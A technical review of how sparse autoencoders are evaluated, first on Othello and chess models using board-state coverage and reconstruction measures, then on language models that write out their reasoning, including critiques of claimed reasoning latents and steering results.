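In a board game, a program can replay the moves and work out what stands on every square after each one. Researchers can therefore label each activation with the true position and check whether the SAE's latents reflect it, without relying on an automated judge to infer each latent's meaning from examples. They can't do this with ordinary text, because nobody can list everything a language model should represent halfway through a paragraph.

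Linear probes can read the board state from Othello-GPT's activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained with correct labels to identify a property from an activation. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, trained probes to tell whether a square is empty, holds a disc of the player to move or holds an opponent's disc. At layer 5 the probes were right 99.4% of the time. Comparing an SAE's features with the known board states tests whether it finds the same information when trained without labels.

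### Huben's nine classifiers

In early 2024, Robert Huben ran this check on a newly trained Othello model with the same number of layers and dimensions as Othello-GPT. Each of the 64 squares has three possible states, which gives 192 properties. Huben counted a classifier as accurate if its AUROC exceeded 0.9. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher value to a random position with the property than to a random position without it, so 0.5 is chance. Linear probes passed for 180 properties, all except those of the four centre squares. The SAE had 1,024 latents and left 17% of the variance unexplained. Individual latents passed for only 9 of the 180 properties.

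All nine latents detected whether a square was empty. This is the easy part of the task, because a square stays empty until its move appears in the transcript, whereas a disc's colour depends on every later flip. The best latent for colour, which scored 0.86, was for a corner, where discs never flip. At face value, this supported the MIT students' view that SAEs miss whatever takes several steps to compute.

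Readers of the report doubted the model, which predicted illegal moves about 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original Othello-GPT. But another team reported very similar results on layer 6 of the original, so poor training can't be the whole explanation. The layer and the SAE's design mattered more. Huben had used layer 6 and made the encoder and decoder share their weights. With separate weights and earlier layers, the count rose from 9 to 33.

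Another researcher then used Huben's code to try other ways of enforcing sparsity at layer 3. A version of TopK that shrinks the smaller latents instead of setting them to zero did best, with 45 accurate classifiers. Reconstruction error predicted these counts poorly. One SAE left 7.7% of the variance unexplained and had 21 accurate classifiers, while another left 18.5% unexplained and had 43. The SAEs also differed in sparsity, which may account for much of this. An SAE trained without any sparsity penalty, which would be expected to reconstruct very well, had one accurate classifier.

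Several readers also questioned whether an SAE should have one latent per square. Huben had found a latent that was most active when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white discs. If such lines are common, one latent for the whole line is sparser than five latents for its squares. The line latent is a poor classifier for F4, because F4 is often white when the rest of the line isn't. But F4 is white whenever the latent is strongly active, and a test that only checks for one accurate latent per square misses this information.

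### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues introduced two measures that separate these cases in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024). They tested SAEs on the original Othello-GPT and on a chess model with the same architecture. The chess model learned from the text of 16 million human games, read one character at a time, and 99.8% of its moves are legal. The SAEs in their main results were all trained on the residual stream after the sixth layer.

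The tests start from "board state properties", which are yes-or-no questions about the position that a program can answer. For Othello, each property is whether a given square holds a given player's disc, which makes 64 × 2 = 128 properties. For chess, each is whether a given square holds a given one of the 12 kinds of piece, which makes 64 × 12 = 768. A second set of properties for chess covers tactical and strategic features such as forks and pins.

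To turn latents into yes-or-no answers, Karvonen and colleagues choose a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. Latent $i$ counts as "on" for an activation $x$ if its value exceeds that fraction of its maximum:

$$\phi_{i,t}(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ z_i(x) > t\, z_i^{\max}, \quad \text{otherwise } 0.$$

They score these answers with F1, which combines precision (how often the property holds when the latent is on) and recall (how often the latent is on when the property holds):

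$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Coverage takes the best single latent for each property $g$ in the set $G$ and averages the scores:

$$\text{coverage}_t = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_i\ F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g).$$

Board reconstruction lets latents work together. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues list every property that each latent indicates with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they predict that a property holds whenever at least one latent listed for it is on. If $P_t(x)$ is the board predicted in this way and $b(x)$ the true one, the score averages F1 over the set $D$ of test positions:

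$$\text{reconstruction}_t = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} F_1\big(P_t(x);\, b(x)\big).$$

They try several thresholds and report the best result. Neither measure counts empty squares, so an SAE can't score well by detecting the easy property that Huben's latents detected.

A small example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose an opponent's disc stands on D3 in 100 of 250 positions, and three latents respond to different arrangements that include it:

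| Latent | On, disc present | On, disc absent | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| B | 35 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| C | 20 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Any of the three | 95 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Latent A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, so its F1 is 0.8/1.4, or 0.57. D3 contributes 0.57 to coverage because A is the best single latent. Together, the three latents detect 95 of the 100 discs, which raises F1 to 0.96.

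The measures can also diverge in the other direction. A fourth latent that is on in 90 of the positions with the disc and in 30 without it would have an F1 of 0.82, which improves coverage, but its precision of 0.75 is too low for it to be used in the reconstruction. This happens with the chess property "the player to move can give check", for which the best coverage is 0.54 and the best reconstruction is only 0.27.

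### Results for Othello and chess

The best scores on the contents of squares were:

| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The Othello SAEs contain nearly all the information needed to rebuild the board, but it is spread across latents that each activate on only some of the relevant positions. Karvonen and colleagues give the same explanation for chess, where many latents represent combinations such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. They interpret the remaining gap between the SAEs and the probes as a sign that the SAEs miss some of what the model represents.

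Cao and colleagues, who reused the evaluation code, point out that it divides the total F1 score for Othello by 192 properties, although only 128 can score because empty squares don't count. The highest possible coverage is therefore 0.667. If the published SAE coverage of 0.52 has the same denominator, the average F1 over the properties that count is 0.78, and the random model's 0.27 becomes about 0.41. In that case, the probes' 0.99 must have a different denominator because it exceeds the ceiling, and the gap between SAEs and probes is smaller than the table suggests.

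#### How much the controls rule out

Trained language models were hard to distinguish from ones with random weights by their interpretability scores, but board reconstruction separates trained and untrained models clearly. In Othello, the score is 0.95 for the trained model and 0.08 for the untrained one, so the list of moves alone can't explain the higher score.

The control is much less reassuring for some of the strategic chess properties. The SAE on the random chess model reached a reconstruction score of 0.95 for whether the player still has a queen, compared with 0.97 on the trained model. For castling rights, the scores were 0.75 and 0.98. An SAE can detect such properties in an untrained network because the stage of the game or a fragment of the notation reveals them.

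Karvonen and colleagues excluded pieces on their starting squares from the published chess scores to remove a similar shortcut. Early in a game, most pieces are still on those squares, so the length of the transcript is enough to guess much of the position. An SAE on the first layer, where probes find very little information about the board, scored 0.52 when these pieces were counted and 0.01 when they were not.

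#### Forks and pins

Tactical properties are closer to what people usually mean by reasoning, and the SAEs did worse on them. For forks, the best coverage was 0.38 and the best reconstruction was 0.13. For pins, the figures were 0.33 and 0.20, and even the random model had a coverage of 0.25. But linear probes also scored only 0.68 on forks and 0.67 on pins. The model may not represent these properties as single directions, or may not represent them at all. In either case, no SAE could find them. The SAEs did well on whether an en passant capture (a special pawn move) is available, a rarer property that the model clearly represents. The probe scored 0.96, and the SAEs reached a coverage of 0.90.

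*Chessformer* (2026) reports more favourable results on tactics in a different chess model, MAIA-3, which has one token per square instead of per character. It uses a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of a model's MLP layers from their input. Many of the resulting features correspond to forks and pins, and are most active at the squares involved. This finding is based on the positions that activate each feature most, not on F1 scores, so a feature that looks like a perfect fork detector could still miss most forks.

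### Where the older measures agree and disagree

Plotting loss recovered against L0 for many SAEs gives a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. In both games, coverage and board reconstruction were highest around the elbow of this curve, where additional active latents begin to improve the loss only slightly. Karvonen and colleagues also inspected latents by hand and found those from this region the easiest to interpret. Loss recovered and L0 therefore work well for choosing a sparsity level.

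L0 and loss recovered worked less well for comparing SAEs at similar points on the curve. Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on these two measures, but the larger ones were consistently better on both board measures. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, had similar loss curves to SAEs trained with p-annealing, which gradually makes the sparsity penalty behave more like L0. The p-annealing SAEs scored better on the board measures, even though the Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss on chess.

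These comparisons use loss recovered, so they don't test squared error directly, but one result is relevant to it. Karvonen and colleagues measured how much the L1 penalty shrinks reconstructions, and found a ratio of about 0.98 in chess and 0.80 in Othello (1 means no shrinkage). If an SAE returned exactly 0.8 times each activation, measured from the mean, its FVU would be 0.04 even though it had missed no features. Some of the error on Othello may be harmless shrinkage of this kind. Both games would count as reasoning tasks, so the difference between them also shows that knowing a task involves reasoning is little help in predicting reconstruction.

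SAEs with similar L0 can also differ widely in board reconstruction. Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on layer 5 of Othello-GPT, each with 8,192 latents and an L0 between 184 and 260. Board reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, a factor of two. The designs don't account for all of this difference, because five of the SAEs came from the 2024 collection and were trained on raw activations, while the other three were trained on rescaled ones.

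#### Qualities that the board measures miss

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied both measures to the chess model and found that the Matryoshka design, which did well on SAEBench, was comparable to the other designs at an L0 of up to 150 and slightly worse above that. This may be because the contents of different squares don't form a hierarchy, and absorption is unlikely without one. A good board score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary would avoid absorption on text.

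#### The first move of a game

Cao and colleagues also report that at layer 5 of Othello-GPT, the activation at the first move has a length of about 300, compared with about 23 at every other position. Over a sequence of 59 moves, the first accounts for about three quarters of the total squared length, which affects any reconstruction error measured on the model. Othello has only four legal opening moves, so an SAE could easily learn the four corresponding activations, which would make the normalised error look too low, as with the first tokens in GPT-2. If the SAE reproduced them badly, their errors would dominate the MSE. Cao and colleagues drop the first position from their analysis of how activations change from move to move, and a comparison with text should drop it too.

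### Rules for individual latents at different depths

Karvonen and colleagues' main results come from one layer, and other layers can give different results. Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained SAEs on all eight layers of an Othello model and looked for latents that predict whether a disc is "stable", meaning that no later move can flip it. They found most of these latents in layers 2 to 4. One latent in layer 2 reached an AUROC above 0.8 for 24 different squares, so it can't be specific to any one of them. Discs tend to become stable late in the game, so a latent that only tracks the stage of the game might predict stability on many squares. Du and colleagues suspect that their stability latents combine simpler properties, such as occupied edges and corners, and report that the results varied between two random seeds.

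*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a March 2026 UCLA thesis, looks for an explicit rule for every latent instead of starting from a list of squares. Its model has six layers with 128-dimensional activations and was trained on about 5.7 million random games on a 6×6 board. For each latent, the thesis fits a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions that predicts when the latent is active. The questions come from about 700 descriptions of the game, including the contents of each square, recent moves and flipped discs. F1 measures how well the tree's predictions match the latent's activity.

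Legal-move accuracy, which stayed between 99.3% and 99.6% with the SAEs in place, is the share of legal moves among the model's top $k$ predictions in a position with $k$ legal moves. While it hardly changed from layer to layer, the latents became harder to describe with depth:

| Layer | L0 | Latents tested | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 617 | 35.8% | 50% |
| 1 | 45 | 714 | 28.2% | 61% |
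| 2 | 37 | 663 | 20.7% | 64% |
| 3 | 24 | 351 | 15.4% | 64% |
| 4 | 23 | 460 | 10.2% | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 4,108 | 6.8% | 43% |

The fall from 35.8% to 6.8% depends heavily on the strict threshold. At an F1 of 0.90, the share rises at first and drops clearly only in the last layer. So latents in the middle layers more often have a slightly inexact rule than no rule at all. Exact rules are typically very simple. For example, one latent in layer 2 is active until somebody plays on a particular square.

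The last layer has 256 active latents for activations with only 128 dimensions, so its code is hardly sparse. The thesis attributes this to the dense information needed for the final prediction. The 6.8% reflects both the layer's depth and its much higher L0.

The F1 scores are probably inflated as well, because the thesis uses balanced samples, with equal numbers of positions where the latent is active and inactive. On such a sample, a tree that catches 99% of a latent's activations and wrongly predicts activation on 1% of the other positions has an F1 of 0.99. If the latent is active on only 1% of positions in real games, half of the tree's positive predictions are wrong and its F1 is 0.66.

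#### Latents without a rule

To find out why some latents had no good rule, the thesis also fitted random forests of 100 trees. For 20.0% of SAE latents and 13.1% of transcoder latents, neither a single tree nor a forest reached an F1 of 0.90. The thesis concludes that its search for rules was powerful enough but its list of descriptions lacks the concepts these latents stand for. Missing descriptions are a likely cause, especially since most of the unexplained latents in one deep layer seemed to involve the directions of flips, but a latent that mixes unrelated features would fail the same test. The 20.0% may also be too low, because the thesis reports that a single tree and a forest both exceeded 0.90 for 70.3% of SAE latents, while its figures by layer put a single tree above 0.90 for only about 50%.

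The thesis argues that near-perfect accuracy rules out poor training as the reason for unexplained latents. This doesn't fully follow, because the SAEs were trained on the model's prediction loss and an L0 penalty, with no squared-error term. They had to preserve the next move but could drop or rearrange information the output doesn't need, so their MSE could be high. The thesis shows that a sparse code can carry what the model needs for legal play, but not that the code resembles the original activations.

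Some of the latents affect play as expected. In one position, an experiment set ten latents in layer 4 that responded to an opponent's disc on a certain square to zero. This raised the probability of moves that would be legal only without that disc from 20.0% to 34.1%, while changing an unrelated latent raised it only to 20.4%. All six experiments of this kind in the thesis come from a single game.

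### Consequences for the 2023 claim

The MIT students thought SAEs suit reasoning poorly because the MSEs were high and they couldn't interpret the latents. They wrote that the method "does not seem sufficient for this Othello model". Karvonen and colleagues used the same model and recovered the colours of the discs from their best SAE with an F1 of 0.95. Those colours are the result of many moves, so a sparse code can hold the outcome of a many-step computation, which the students had doubted.

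The later work also suggests why the students' latents looked meaningless. Someone who looks through a latent's top boards for a familiar pattern, such as the area of the last move, will easily miss that three particular squares always have the same contents. A program that checks the precision for every square finds this at once. The students never ran this check, so their dictionaries may have captured more of the board than they noticed.

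The students' dictionaries may also have been poor. The students used layers 0 to 4, probably the MLP outputs, and their L0 is unknown. Karvonen and colleagues instead used the residual stream after the sixth layer and picked the best result from hundreds of SAEs. Huben's first SAE shows how much an unlucky choice of layer and design can hide, and the range from 0.464 to 0.938 shows that weak Othello dictionaries are still easy to produce.

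A weaker version of the students' claim still holds. Single latents often don't match single squares, SAEs still recover less of the board than probes do, and exact rules become rarer in deeper layers. The board measures can't show whether these problems are worse on Othello than on language, because English has no equivalent of the 128 square properties and Pythia therefore has no coverage score to compare with Othello's 0.52.

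## Reconstruction error on language models' reasoning text

Written reasoning should be easier to compare with ordinary text than Othello is, because one language model can process both. Gemma Scope made this kind of comparison and reported low delta loss on DeepMind Mathematics, but those problems don't include written-out solutions. Since 2025, several groups have trained SAEs on models that write out their steps. Most were looking for latents that represent behaviours such as checking an answer, and published little about reconstruction error.

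### What the published errors measure

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They used a billion training tokens, half from conversations with chatbots and half from OpenThoughts-114k, which contains R1's solutions to problems in mathematics, science and code. The SAE has 65,536 latents, of which an average of 85 are active on each token. It explains 84.2% of the variance, so its FVU is 0.158.

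This figure combines reasoning and conversation, so it doesn't show which had the higher error. If the test data contained equal amounts of both with equal variance, an FVU of 0.10 on conversation and 0.216 on reasoning would average to 0.158, as would the same values swapped.

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, write that their MSE fell from 0.69 to 0.48 during training, but their table lists those values as the total loss, including penalties, and shows the MSE falling from 0.680 to 0.454. Both pairs of numbers were measured on questions rather than written reasoning. Each activation is an average over the tokens of a question, taken before the model, GPT-2 Medium, has answered anything. They trained a separate SAE for each of three question sets (ARC-Challenge, StrategyQA and LogiQA), but the table has only one series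 of losses and doesn't identify the set.

The datasets are also small. Each supplied the same 300 questions for both training and evaluation. Each SAE has 256 latents, almost one per question, so it could get a low error by memorising the questions. The LogiQA prompts also contain almost no words, because they omit the passages, which that dataset stores in a separate field.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained SAEs on written reasoning, but averaged the activations over each sentence. Their dictionaries have only 5 to 50 latents, with three active per sentence. They trained a 15-latent SAE five times on Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, with final losses of 0.693 to 0.695. The loss is a squared error, but they don't say how they scaled the activations, so it can't be converted into an FVU. If the total variance was 1, the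 15 latents explained about 31% of it.

The largest model in this group is DeepSeek-R1 itself, with 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced two SAEs for it in 2025, one trained on a custom set of reasoning problems and the other on OpenR1-Math, a large collection of mathematical reasoning. Neither the announcement nor the model card, *DeepSeek-R1-SAE-l37*, gives a reconstruction error.

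| Source | Activations | Latents | Active at once | Published error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galichin and colleagues | Every token, reasoning and chat | 65,536 | 85 | FVU 0.158 |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Average over each sentence of reasoning | 15 | 3 | Loss 0.693–0.695, scale unknown |
| Meherab and colleagues | Average over each question | 256 | 13 | MSE 0.454, scale unknown |
| Goodfire | R1 on reasoning problems, and on mathematics | Not given | Not given | None |

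These errors can be safely compared only within a single project, such as between Venhoff and colleagues' five runs, and those comparisons don't involve ordinary text. The two values near 0.69 match by coincidence. One is a final loss on sentences from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the other is a loss from early in training on questions processed by GPT-2 Medium.

Goodfire's observations also suggest that measuring FVU fairly on R1 would take some care. More than 95% of R1's English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,", usually as part of a stock phrase about what the user has asked. Goodfire found tokens with far stronger activations than normal near the end of that phrase. Dropping the first token of the response removes most such outliers in some other models, but it would leave these in the data and could make the FVU look too low. Goodfire also found that the active latents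 changed greatly between the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer, so the FVU for each part needs to be computed with that part's own mean.

### Tokens, delimiters and sentences

Analyzing sentences instead of tokens can change the error by a large factor even when the SAE has learned the same thing. Suppose an activation is the sum of a part that is constant within each sentence, with variance 0.2, and a part that varies independently from token to token, with variance 0.8. An SAE that reproduces the first part perfectly and misses the second has an FVU of 0.8 on single tokens.

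When activations are averaged over sentences of 20 tokens, the sentence part keeps its variance of 0.2, but the token part mostly cancels, and its variance falls to 0.8/20, or 0.04. The FVU is then 0.04/0.24, or about 0.17. The SAE still captures only the sentence part, but averaging has removed most of what it missed.

Sparsity also means something different when it is counted per sentence rather than per token. A limit of three active latents per sentence is far tighter than 85 per token, which allows up to 1,700 values for a 20-token sentence. Venhoff and colleagues chose the tight limit because they wanted a short list of reasoning behaviours and assumed that a sentence serves one to three of them.

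In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a third unit, the step. They split a model's solution into steps at a delimiter symbol and keep only the activation at that symbol, assuming it summarises the step. They trained their main SAE, which has 2,048 latents, on activations from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's answers to 500 mathematics questions.

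Computing the FVU only on delimiter tokens can raise it. In ordinary text, much of the variance comes from which word is present, and an SAE can capture this easily with latents for particular words. Suppose word identity accounts for 0.6 of a total variance of 1, and context accounts for 0.4. If the SAE captures all the variance from word identity and half the variance from context, the FVU over all tokens is 0.2. At the delimiter the word is always the same, so only the context varies, and capturing half of that variance gives an FVU of 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.

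A coarse SAE can still be useful. Venhoff and colleagues used theirs to decide how to steer a base model that had not been trained in long reasoning. Wherever the base model and the reasoning model disagreed about the next token, the SAE's most active latent determined a category of behaviour, and a separately trained direction pushed the base model towards it. For two pairs of models, this closed about 77% of the accuracy gap on mathematics problems. Choosing the category at random closed only 20% to 28%. The latents therefore carry information about what the reasoning model is doing, but the experiment doesn't use the SAE's reconstructions, so the result doesn't depend on how accurate they are.

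The 15-latent dictionaries also look very stable across random seeds. In these dictionaries, 93.3% of latents had a match in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.7, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs. However, according to an appendix, similarities between latents within a single dictionary were near 1.0. If this is literally true, the latents' directions are almost parallel, and even unrelated latents from two runs could pass the 0.7 threshold.

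### Llama Scope R1

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of reasoning and ordinary text is *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill*, a public set of SAEs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University. Its three versions differ in their training text. Judging by the folder names, one was trained on 800 million tokens of OpenR1-Math-220k (mathematical reasoning), another on 800 million tokens of SlimPajama (web text), and the third on 400 million tokens of each. All three use the same model and the same total amount of data, and all are available with about 32,000 latents.

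OpenMOSS hasn't published the error on each kind of text with the release. The repository's 31-byte README doesn't list any error, and neither does *Llama Scope R1*, the release's page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents.

Anyone with enough hardware to run an 8-billion-parameter model could fill the gap, since the SAEs already exist. Scoring each version on unseen mathematical reasoning and web text would give six FVUs, a cross-evaluation grid like the one for chat and The Pile with an extra row for the mixed dictionary. That row would be the most interesting because the mixed dictionary was trained on the same number of tokens of both kinds of text, while each of the other two has an advantage on its own kind.

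Even with equal numbers of tokens, the mathematical solutions are the narrower domain, so a lower error on them might come from their shared layout and stock phrases. A higher error at equal L0 would be much harder to attribute to other causes, and would be the first good evidence from a model that writes out its reasoning to support the MIT students' suspicion.

### Prompts with and without worked examples

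Chen, Plaat and van Stein, in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (2026), also compare separately trained dictionaries, using Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B on school mathematics problems. They trained one SAE on prompts with three examples solved step by step before the problem, and the other on prompts with only the problem. They took the activations from layer 2 at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any steps, so the comparison concerns how a model reads a prompt about reasoning. The conference paper doesn't give a reconstruction error for either SAE.

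They report that activations were sparser with the worked examples, especially in the larger model, and take this as a sign of more structured internal computation. There are simpler explanations. Their measure counts how many of an activation's numbers exceed a fixed threshold, so if the worked examples halved every number, the count would fall with no change in structure. The three examples are also identical in every prompt, which probably makes the final activations more alike.

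Counts of active latents are no easier to compare between two dictionaries. Suppose two features always occur together after worked examples but separately in plain prompts. An SAE trained on activations after worked examples can represent the pair with one latent, while one trained on plain prompts needs two. The first SAE's code is then sparser even for an activation that contains the same information. A sparser code may also reconstruct the activation less accurately, and only measuring each dictionary's reconstruction error could rule that out.

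The length limit may also have mattered. Chen and colleagues cut prompts at 256 tokens, and a problem of this type with its full solution often takes more than 100. Three solved examples could fill the prompt and leave little or no room for the problem to be solved.

Their causal test also depends on whether they used one SAE or two, which they don't specify for this step. They took the values of some latents from the run with worked examples, inserted them into the run without, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. In the larger model the probability rose, and randomly chosen latents often raised it more than those whose values differed most between the runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is spread over many latents. But if each run went through its own SAE, latent 50 in one dictionary is unrelated to latent 50 in the other, and the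 swap would insert more or less arbitrary directions.

### Evidence for reasoning latents

A dictionary that reconstructs reasoning text well could still consist mostly of latents for that text's vocabulary. In the mixed Llama Scope R1 dictionary for layer 21, for example, Neuronpedia's automatic description of latent 28313 is "discussion of mathematical formulas and geometric concepts such as distance". But the ten tokens it promotes most are all forms of the letter B. The latent may respond to labels such as "point B", which are common in geometry problems.

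Galichin and colleagues make the most detailed case that some latents do more than this. They picked ten words that are much more common in R1's reasoning than in the reference solutions. They then scored each latent by how much of its activity falls within a few tokens of those words, and penalized latents that respond to only some of the ten. They selected 46 of the 200 highest-scoring latents by hand, choosing those whose examples seemed to show uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

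To test whether these latents affect reasoning, they added a latent's direction to the model's activations at twice its maximum strength while the model solved problems. These are some of the results, with the average length of the reasoning in thousands of tokens:

| Latent added | AIME 2024 | Length | MATH-500 | Length | GPQA Diamond | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 12.4 | 93.2% | 3.9 | 50.0% | 7.9 |
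| 4395 | 56.7% | 14.7 | 95.4% | 4.1 | 52.0% | 8.5 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 14.1 | 94.0% | 4.7 | 51.0% | 9.0 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 12.0 | 95.0% | 3.6 | 53.0% | 7.5 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 11.1 | 93.0% | 3.4 | 46.5% | 6.7 |

The largest gain, from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME, is four problems out of 30. Galichin and colleagues chose most of the steered latents for their scores on MATH-500, so selection alone should produce some improvement on that test. Their abstract combines a gain of 2.2 points with reasoning that is 20.5% longer, but these results come from different latents (4395 and 16778). Latent 61104 improved all three scores with slightly shorter reasoning, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the gains. Results for randomly chosen latents would have helped show how much steering any latent by this amount changes the scores.

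Their other evidence comes from comparing models. They trained an SAE on the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, with web text, and then fine-tuned it in two stages on the reasoning model, the reasoning text or both. At each stage they counted how many of the reasoning latents had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

| What the SAE had learned from | The 46 chosen latents | All 200 candidates |
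|---|---|---|
| Base model, web text | 0% | 6% |
| The same, then reasoning model, web text | 0% | 9% |
| The same as in the first row, then base model, reasoning text | 4% | 17% |
| Base model on reasoning text, then reasoning model on reasoning text | 60% | 78% |
| Reasoning model on web text, then on reasoning text | 51% | 73% |

Galichin and colleagues conclude that the features exist only in models with reasoning ability. But the SAE in the second row was trained on the reasoning model itself, and none of the 46 latents appeared, because the SAE didn't need them to reconstruct the model's activations on its training text. A latent's absence from a dictionary therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the feature.

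The third row is better evidence, since the base model processed the same kind of reasoning text and only 4% of the latents appeared. However, as Galichin and colleagues acknowledge, fine-tuning could have rotated a direction far enough to fall below the 0.7 threshold. Venhoff and colleagues' results also suggest that this base model lacks reasoning features, since steering Llama-3.1-8B closed at most 1.2% of its gap to the distilled model on three sets of problems. For models trained by reinforcement learning instead of imitation, steering closed about 76% of the gap on average, which suggests that those base models already had most of the necessary behaviours. The absence of reasoning features from the base model may therefore be specific to distillation.

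### Cue words and counterexamples

Ma and colleagues doubt that such latents represent reasoning. A latent that represents only the word "Wait" would still be more active on reasoning than on other text, and steering with it could affect reasoning by making the model write "Wait" and then check its answer.

An experiment in 22 configurations of model, layer and reasoning dataset tested whether individual latents respond to particular tokens. Each configuration used the 100 latents whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. A few of the tokens or short phrases most associated with each latent were inserted into the web text, and the rise in its activation was measured in standard deviations. Between 45% and 90% of the latents responded.

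These percentages include weak effects, from 0.2 standard deviations up. In the 14 configurations that Ma and colleagues report in most detail, an average of 44% of latents showed a large effect (0.8 standard deviations or more) and 26% showed no appreciable effect. They also classified each latent by whichever way of inserting tokens produced the largest effect, which makes finding an effect more likely. Because the baseline is the unmodified text, part of the response could come from disrupting the passage rather than from the particular tokens inserted.

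For latents that didn't respond, Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to propose what each latent detects and write two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that activated the latent above half its maximum on real reasoning. The other was a paraphrase of real reasoning that kept the meaning but reduced the activation to below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop after three successes of each kind. None of the 248 latents tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classed 236 as false leads with high confidence. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

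The 248 latents include 40 from Galichin and colleagues' SAE. Ma and colleagues selected candidates by a different score, so they didn't directly test Galichin and colleagues' 46 latents. Ma and colleagues' objection may apply even more strongly to those 46, because Galichin and colleagues looked for latents that are active around particular words.

None of the 248 latents passed, but the strength of this evidence depends on whether any latent could pass. A determined writer can probably find three odd exceptions for most latents, including those that everyone accepts as meaningful. The main experiments don't include a control, such as a well-understood latent for Arabic text, to show how strict the procedure is. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, so the procedure was unlikely to detect a latent that follows an argument over several paragraphs.

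The two groups' steering results conflict less than they seem. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with three latents, also at twice their maximum strength, and accuracy never improved. The group calls the changes minimal or negative, but one latent cut the score on GPQA Diamond from 37.9% to 13.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. So large a drop looks more like damage to the model than a test of what the latent means. Galichin and colleagues used a different model and had tried several strengths beforehand.

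Zhang and colleagues weakened or strengthened a "reflection" direction from their delimiter SAE, which changed the number of steps in which the model re-examines its work from 90.5 to between 58.6 and 166.9 on a set of competition problems. The direction clearly influences this behaviour, but the experiments do not show whether it does so by representing reflection or by making the words that begin a reflective step more likely.

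Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to individual latents chosen by difference in activity. A latent might respond to both a cue and some part of the reasoning, or the reasoning might be spread over many latents, and their tests would miss both cases.

### How sparse coding can keep the cue and lose the rest

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect cue latents. They model an activation during reasoning as

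$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that is always present and $g$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. The variation is random and spread evenly over many directions perpendicular to the cue, and its average squared length is 1.

Let $a = 3$ and $b = 1$. The average squared length of $h$ is then 9 + 1, or 10. An SAE that keeps the cue and discards everything else has a squared error of 1, so it leaves only 10% of the squared length unexplained, which sounds like a good reconstruction.

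The FVU is very different. The cue is the same every time, so the mean activation is $3v_1$ and the variance around it is 1. The squared error is also 1, so the FVU is 1, the same as if the SAE always returned the mean.

Even the FVU can be low despite this failure if it is measured on a mixture of texts. If we add an equal number of ordinary activations with the same amount of variation but no cue, the mean becomes $1.5v_1$ and the variance becomes 2.25 + 1, or 3.25. An SAE with a single latent for the cue still has an error of 1, but its FVU is 0.31. It appears to explain 69% of the variance, but all of that is the difference between the two kinds of text. The same can happen within reasoning text if the cue appears on only some tokens.

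An L1 penalty pushes the SAE towards this solution. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the threshold for an active latent is again 0.2, and the cue's value falls only from 3 to 2.8. If the variation is spread over 100 directions, its typical size along each is 0.1, which is below the threshold, and the reconstruction keeps only about 1% of its squared length. If the same variation is spread over 4 directions, its typical size along each is 0.5, and the reconstruction keeps about half. Ma and colleagues prove that the share kept falls exponentially as the number of directions grows. TopK is similarly limited. With 20 active latents and 1,000 directions, it can keep at most about 34% of the squared length on average.

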